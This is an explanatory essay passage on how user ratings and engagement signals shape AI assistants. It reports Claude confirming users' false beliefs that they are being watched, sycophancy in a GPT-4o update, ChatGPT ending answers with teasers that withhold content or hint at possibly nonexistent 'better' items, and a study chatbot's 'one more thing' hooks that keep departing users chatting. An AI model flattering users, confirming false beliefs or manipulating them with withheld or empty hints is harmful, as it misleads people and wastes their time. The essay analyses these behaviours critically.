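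Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with the assistant's, or letting the assistant decide personal matters for them. They used Claude to classify the conversations on a four-level scale of severity. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a person's.

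Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' claims that relatives or government agencies were secretly watching them, and the users built further suspicions on each confirmation.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to find out how users felt about such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

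The ratings were more mixed when the conversation showed resulting harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share was well below average among users who had acted against their own values or made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

Users' later messages help explain the difference. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned and wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. By contrast, most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

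Thumbs ratings seem to have worked when users already knew that something had gone wrong. A person who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to give a thumbs-down, and asking again a month later might not help. Defining user value by considered judgement doesn't always solve this problem, because people can think carefully about a conversation and still not know that it misled them.

Sharma and colleagues could see later regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they probably missed many cases. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful Claude. People who arrive wanting confirmation may give high ratings for other reasons.

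A trained reward model also won't necessarily favour the behaviour that users rate highly. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each and selected those the reward model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering responses much. On these prompts, the reward model didn't encourage such responses as users' ratings might have, but it wouldn't have done much to reduce them either.

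### The case for keeping the ratings

Approval data also reveals real faults. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can often tell better than a paid rater whether code runs on their computer or whether an answer missed the point of their question. Claude's users also gave low ratings when they regretted what they had done. On this view, OpenAI erred by giving approval too much weight and by releasing the model without checking for the fault that approval was most likely to hide.

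OpenAI's explanation supports this, since the company says its main reward had limited sycophancy until the April changes weakened that reward. But choosing a better weight requires measuring the damage. When Meta increased the weight on Love reactions, its researchers could see the helpfulness scores fall. OpenAI had no comparable sycophancy score in its release process, so that process would not have shown that the weight was too high.

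Lowe, however, thinks that including thumbs-up ratings at all is risky, because people don't understand all the ways this can go wrong. Using only thumbs-down ratings would avoid directly rewarding praise, but people can also give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects them, and training on those ratings would discourage corrections.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the learned reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and they show that it changes the trained model as little as possible while meeting that condition. In practice, the method requires reliable detection of both the false beliefs and the agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

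In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that approval of the next response is an incomplete goal for an assistant that helps people with their lives. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as less regret and progress towards a user's goals. Unlike a thumbs rating, which is immediate and tied to a single response, these outcomes appear slowly and are hard to trace to a particular response.

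The sycophancy in the April update was so widespread that a test of the kind OpenAI promised would probably have caught it. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, public sycophancy tests showed no difference when the assistant had learned to misbehave with only 2 per cent of users. The researchers also recommend inspecting suspicious responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, where the assistant is more likely to encounter the users it has learned to treat differently.

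## ChatGPT's offers to continue, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

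User value is close to whether people achieved their goals, but the logs don't record those goals. They do record return visits, which measure use. Meanwhile, many users were complaining that ChatGPT often ended its answers with an offer to do more.

### From questions to teasers

ChatGPT first phrased its offers as questions. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a writer found that neither the setting that seemed to control these questions nor the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" made any difference. The questions stopped only after the writer typed "You should never end a response by asking a question".

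That instruction rules out a kind of sentence, but an assistant can obey it and still make offers by writing "If you want, I can…" instead of "Want me to…?" ChatGPT's offers in general seem to have changed in a similar way by March 2026. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026), published on 11 March, reported with relief that the "Would you like to know more" questions had gone, but other users were finding statements in their place.

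OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March. The company said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the model would make conversations more fluid, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". On Reddit, users soon began posting answers that ended like clickbait headlines. The Spanish news site elDiario.es collected several in a report, which elDiarioAR also ran in Argentina as *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?*. One answer ended by mentioning a mistake, supposedly made by about 70 per cent of installers, that makes acoustic ceilings useless at exactly 100 Hz. Another asked whether the user wanted to know the one thing doctors never think to check.

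Most of the users quoted in the report blamed GPT-5.3 Instant, but TechRadar's writers saw similar endings from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out two days later. Some users told ChatGPT to stop, and one said it apologised profusely and then did it again. Almost all the reactions in these threads were hostile, but people who don't mind a teaser have little reason to start a thread about it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of users objected.

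OpenAI updated the model on 16 March, 13 days after the release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the update as improving "follow-up tone" and reducing "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". On 5 May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default and said it asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported that this reduction applied to requests for casual advice. An update on 28 May was meant to make practical help better paced and less long-winded.

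None of these entries gives a figure, so it's unclear how much the endings changed. Counting phrases wouldn't show this reliably, because "if you want" can introduce a reasonable offer, and an assistant can hint at a secret without using any of the phrases OpenAI listed.

Complaints continued after both updates. In *Serious Report*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum from around the end of the summer, a high-school teacher said that GPT-5.6 ended many answers with two or three suggested next steps despite repeated instructions not to, even in a conversation about how to stop the suggestions. The teacher had seen the same thing with GPT-5.5. Another user suggested that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats might be responsible. A single thread can't show how common the problem was. The teacher's complaint also differed from those in March, because the suggestions interrupted work without holding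 back any part of an answer.

On 7 October, OpenAI began introducing GPT-6 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The model can start answering while it is still working on a question, then add what it finds without another prompt. The announcement doesn't mention offers to continue, but this feature gives users more of the answer automatically, unlike a teaser, which requires them to ask for the rest.

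### How a log scores a withheld answer

In one example that elDiarioAR reported, ChatGPT ended an answer about cars by saying there were three others "even better for your needs", one of them seriously underrated, and offering to show them to the user.

Suppose the user asks for the best family cars within a budget, and ChatGPT lists three before adding the hint. The user says "yes", gets the names of the three better cars and leaves. The table compares this conversation with one in which ChatGPT lists the better cars in its first answer.

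| | Better cars held back | Better cars listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4 | 2 |
| Offers accepted | 1 of 1 | No offer made |
| Follow-up rate | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Requests the user had to make | 2 | 1 |

When a user answers "yes" to ChatGPT's offer to continue, that is a cooperative response, the kind that Google counted in favour of its animal bot. But the user has had to ask twice for the same thing. A conversation in which ChatGPT holds back part of the answer therefore scores better on engagement metrics than one in which it gives the whole answer.

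Users who don't reply to the hint lose more. If 60 users in 100 say yes, the cooperation rate is 60 per cent, but the other 40 leave with the worse list, and some may buy a car from it. If OpenAI rewrote the hint so that 70 users accepted, only 30 would leave with the worse list. Among versions with a hint, then, a higher cooperation rate would mean that more people were well served. But OpenAI could serve all 100 by giving the better list in the first answer, and there would then be no offer to accept and no cooperation rate to measure. A company could also raise the rate by making the first list worse, since users would then have more reason to ask for another.

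ChatGPT could have listed the three better cars instead of the first three without making its answer longer. Google's argument that the basketball bot's teasers spare uninterested listeners the details therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answer about cars.

There may also have been no better cars, because a language model can write that three exist before it has picked any. One Reddit user tested this by editing and resending the same message to find out what the "one trick" was, and got a different answer each time. Even if all the tips were useful, at most one could be the "one trick". Another user noticed that in long conversations ChatGPT eventually hinted at things it had already covered.

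If the hint about the cars was empty, the first answer may have been as good as ChatGPT could give. The user then used another turn to get a list that was no better and might have been worse, and the hint gave them a false reason to prefer it. The log would be the same whether or not the hint was empty.

### When an offer is a separate next step

Some offers follow a complete answer. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer asked ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement was and got an explanation that covered "everything I needed to know". ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is and what the survival rates are. It also offered to say which famous people had had one, adding that "there are quite a few".

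A user who ignores this offer still has a full answer. Accepting it shows some interest in a further subject, so a "yes" here is better evidence of value than the "yes" to more cars.

The TechRadar writer was tempted by ChatGPT's offer about famous people. The article's French version, *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?*, describes how easy it is to spend half an hour reading about Arnold Schwarzenegger, Mick Jagger and Bill Clinton instead of doing something useful. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this would be the impulsive self continuing after the reflective self wants to stop, though the writer's account isn't proof of that.

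Whether an offer to continue proposes a separate step or withholds part of the answer also depends on who is asking. Someone curious about the operation may not need survival rates, but someone due to have it next week probably does and might reasonably expect them in the first answer.

### What a log would need to record

To tell the two kinds of offer apart, a company would have to compare what the user originally asked for with what the user got after saying yes. Raters could read the question, the first answer without its closing line, and the material that followed the "yes", then judge whether that material belonged in the first answer. A language model could do most of the judging if the company regularly checked its judgments against people's.

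Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 offers, users accept 60, and the raters decide that in 45 of those 60 the material belonged in the first answer. The ordinary cooperation rate is 60 per cent, but only 15 offers led to something new that the user chose to have. The 40 offers that users didn't accept need checking too, because those users may have left with an incomplete answer. The company can have the assistant write the offered material and give it to the raters. If they decide that in 30 of these cases it also belonged in the first answer, 75 of the 100 first answers were incomplete.

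The Reddit user's test would help find empty hints. The company could generate the reply to "yes" ten times for the same conversation. If the one mistake that everybody makes is different each time, the hint did not refer to any particular mistake.

The log should also record whether the user or the system wrote each user reply. On 9 October, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message and puts it in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept the message, then send it with or without edits. The feature is on by default for the Pro subscribers who have it. Accepting and sending a prediction unedited takes two key presses and even less thought than typing "yes". A researcher who read a predicted message such as "now add tests for this function" in the log could mistake it for the user's own idea.

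These records would show what an offer contained, but not whether the user was better off. To measure that, a company could randomly assign users to get either the best answer straight away or a weaker answer with a hint. A day later, it could ask both groups whether they got what they asked for and whether it took too long. The survey should include people who ignored the hint, since they stand to lose the most.

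### What keeps people after a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how well a hint can keep someone in a conversation they are about to leave, using a companion chatbot called Jessie that they built on GPT-4. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, then chose one of three ready-made goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or carry on for up to ten minutes.

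The table gives the average amount that each group wrote after Jessie's reply, and how long they stayed.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Complains that the user hasn't given an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
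| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

"One more thing" was the mildest of the five attempts to keep people and by far the most effective. It worked by promising something unspecified, without guilt or threats. The replies were about five words each, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?" Most were too short to have counted under BlenderBot's 20-word label, but all of them would have counted under its "replied" label.

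The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each of the five attempts. Everyone who stayed for "one more thing" showed curiosity, and only 4 per cent objected. Across all five groups, three-quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

Afterwards, participants rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing" on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five groups, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment explained none of the increases.

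The questions about enjoyment measured whether people had expected at the time that continuing would be fun or pleasant, not whether they were later glad to have stayed. The feelings were also not randomly assigned, so the link between curiosity and staying is weaker causal evidence than the effect of the replies.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only "one more thing" with the ordinary goodbye, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after either length of chat. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57.

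### How far this applies to ChatGPT

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps over general assistants because companion apps sell an emotional relationship. Begging a user to stay makes little sense without that relationship, for example after an answer about acoustic ceilings. But curiosity doesn't seem to depend on a relationship, since five minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot was enough to arouse it. If anything, a teaser about the user's own question may arouse more curiosity than a vague promise of one more thing.

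The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to ChatGPT. People who got an ordinary goodbye had almost no reason to write again, so even a few messages were a huge relative increase, whereas ChatGPT's users often have more to ask anyway. Jessie's users were also taking part in a paid study in which they had to wait for her reply, and some may have thought that hearing the "one more thing" was part of the task. The 13 per cent rise in follow-ups that accompanied Google's basketball teasers is probably a more realistic guide.

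The timing also differs, because ChatGPT's teasers come at the end of an answer, when the user may or may not be planning to leave. Few people say they are leaving, even to chatbots designed for conversation. In three collections of such conversations, between 12 and 23 per cent contained a goodbye. So a teaser doesn't usually override a stated wish to stop, whereas Jessie's replies were manipulative because they did.

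In a final experiment, relevant to OpenAI's interest in return visits, the researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye and one of the replies, then asked whether they would consider giving up the app. Threats and begging made people much more likely to say they would. The "One more thing" reply did not, averaging 43 out of 100 against 46 for a neutral goodbye, even though people rated it as more manipulative. A company that tracked only return visits might therefore miss any harm from hooks like this one, even if it noticed the harm from begging.

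However, these people read only one message from an imaginary app. ChatGPT's users saw hooks at the end of many answers, and much of their annoyance was about the repetition, so repeated hooks might drive people away even if a single hook doesn't.

### Whether OpenAI wanted longer conversations

No published evidence shows that engagement signals produced the teasers. elDiario.es asked OpenAI about the new behaviour and got no answer. elDiarioAR quotes the company as denying that it optimises for time spent in ChatGPT, but the wording matches a commitment in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI published that commitment on 16 January, nearly seven weeks before the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, so it can't have been replying to complaints about the teasers.

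Many Reddit users suspected that the teasers were preparation for advertising. By then, some people were already seeing ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing them on 9 February with logged-in American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. It planned to put the ads at the bottom of answers, which gives it a financial reason to want more turns from these users, since each extra answer is another place for an ad.

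A motive isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on it. The company says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5.3 Instant also served subscribers who see no ads, and each extra answer to them costs OpenAI money and brings none in. The teacher who complained about GPT-5.6 was one of these subscribers.

The commitment on time spent doesn't settle the question either, because a company can keep it and still end up with teasers. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings might score teasers highly if users liked being promised a secret. Paid raters might prefer an answer that ends with a promise, since they don't have to ask for the rest. OpenAI may have discouraged closing questions after users complained about them, and the model may have learned to phrase its offers as statements instead. Raters might also have taken the aim of avoiding "dead ends" to mean that every answer should offer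 a next step. These are guesses, and only OpenAI has the training records needed to test them.

OpenAI's next changes are some evidence that it didn't want replies above all. It began removing teasers within two weeks, which probably reduced the number of replies, and in May it also cut back on follow-up questions. But it might have made the same changes if it cared only about use and feared that annoyed users would leave, so the updates don't show which goal it had. Its A/B test results would be stronger evidence, particularly if replies fell and OpenAI released the update anyway.

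OpenAI has used signals from its logs to judge the advertisements. In March, it called the early results encouraging, partly because few users were dismissing the advertisements. But users who dislike an advertisement may scroll past it instead of dismissing it. The company also reported no effect on its measures of users' trust. Trust is more relevant to user value than dismissals are, but OpenAI didn't say how it measures trust.

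Return visits, which OpenAI says it watches, may soon be harder to interpret. In September, the company introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. On 28 October, it began letting dots text some American subscribers, including with updates they hadn't asked for. If someone opens ChatGPT because their dot has just texted them, the visit will count as a return, even though they might not have come back without the text.
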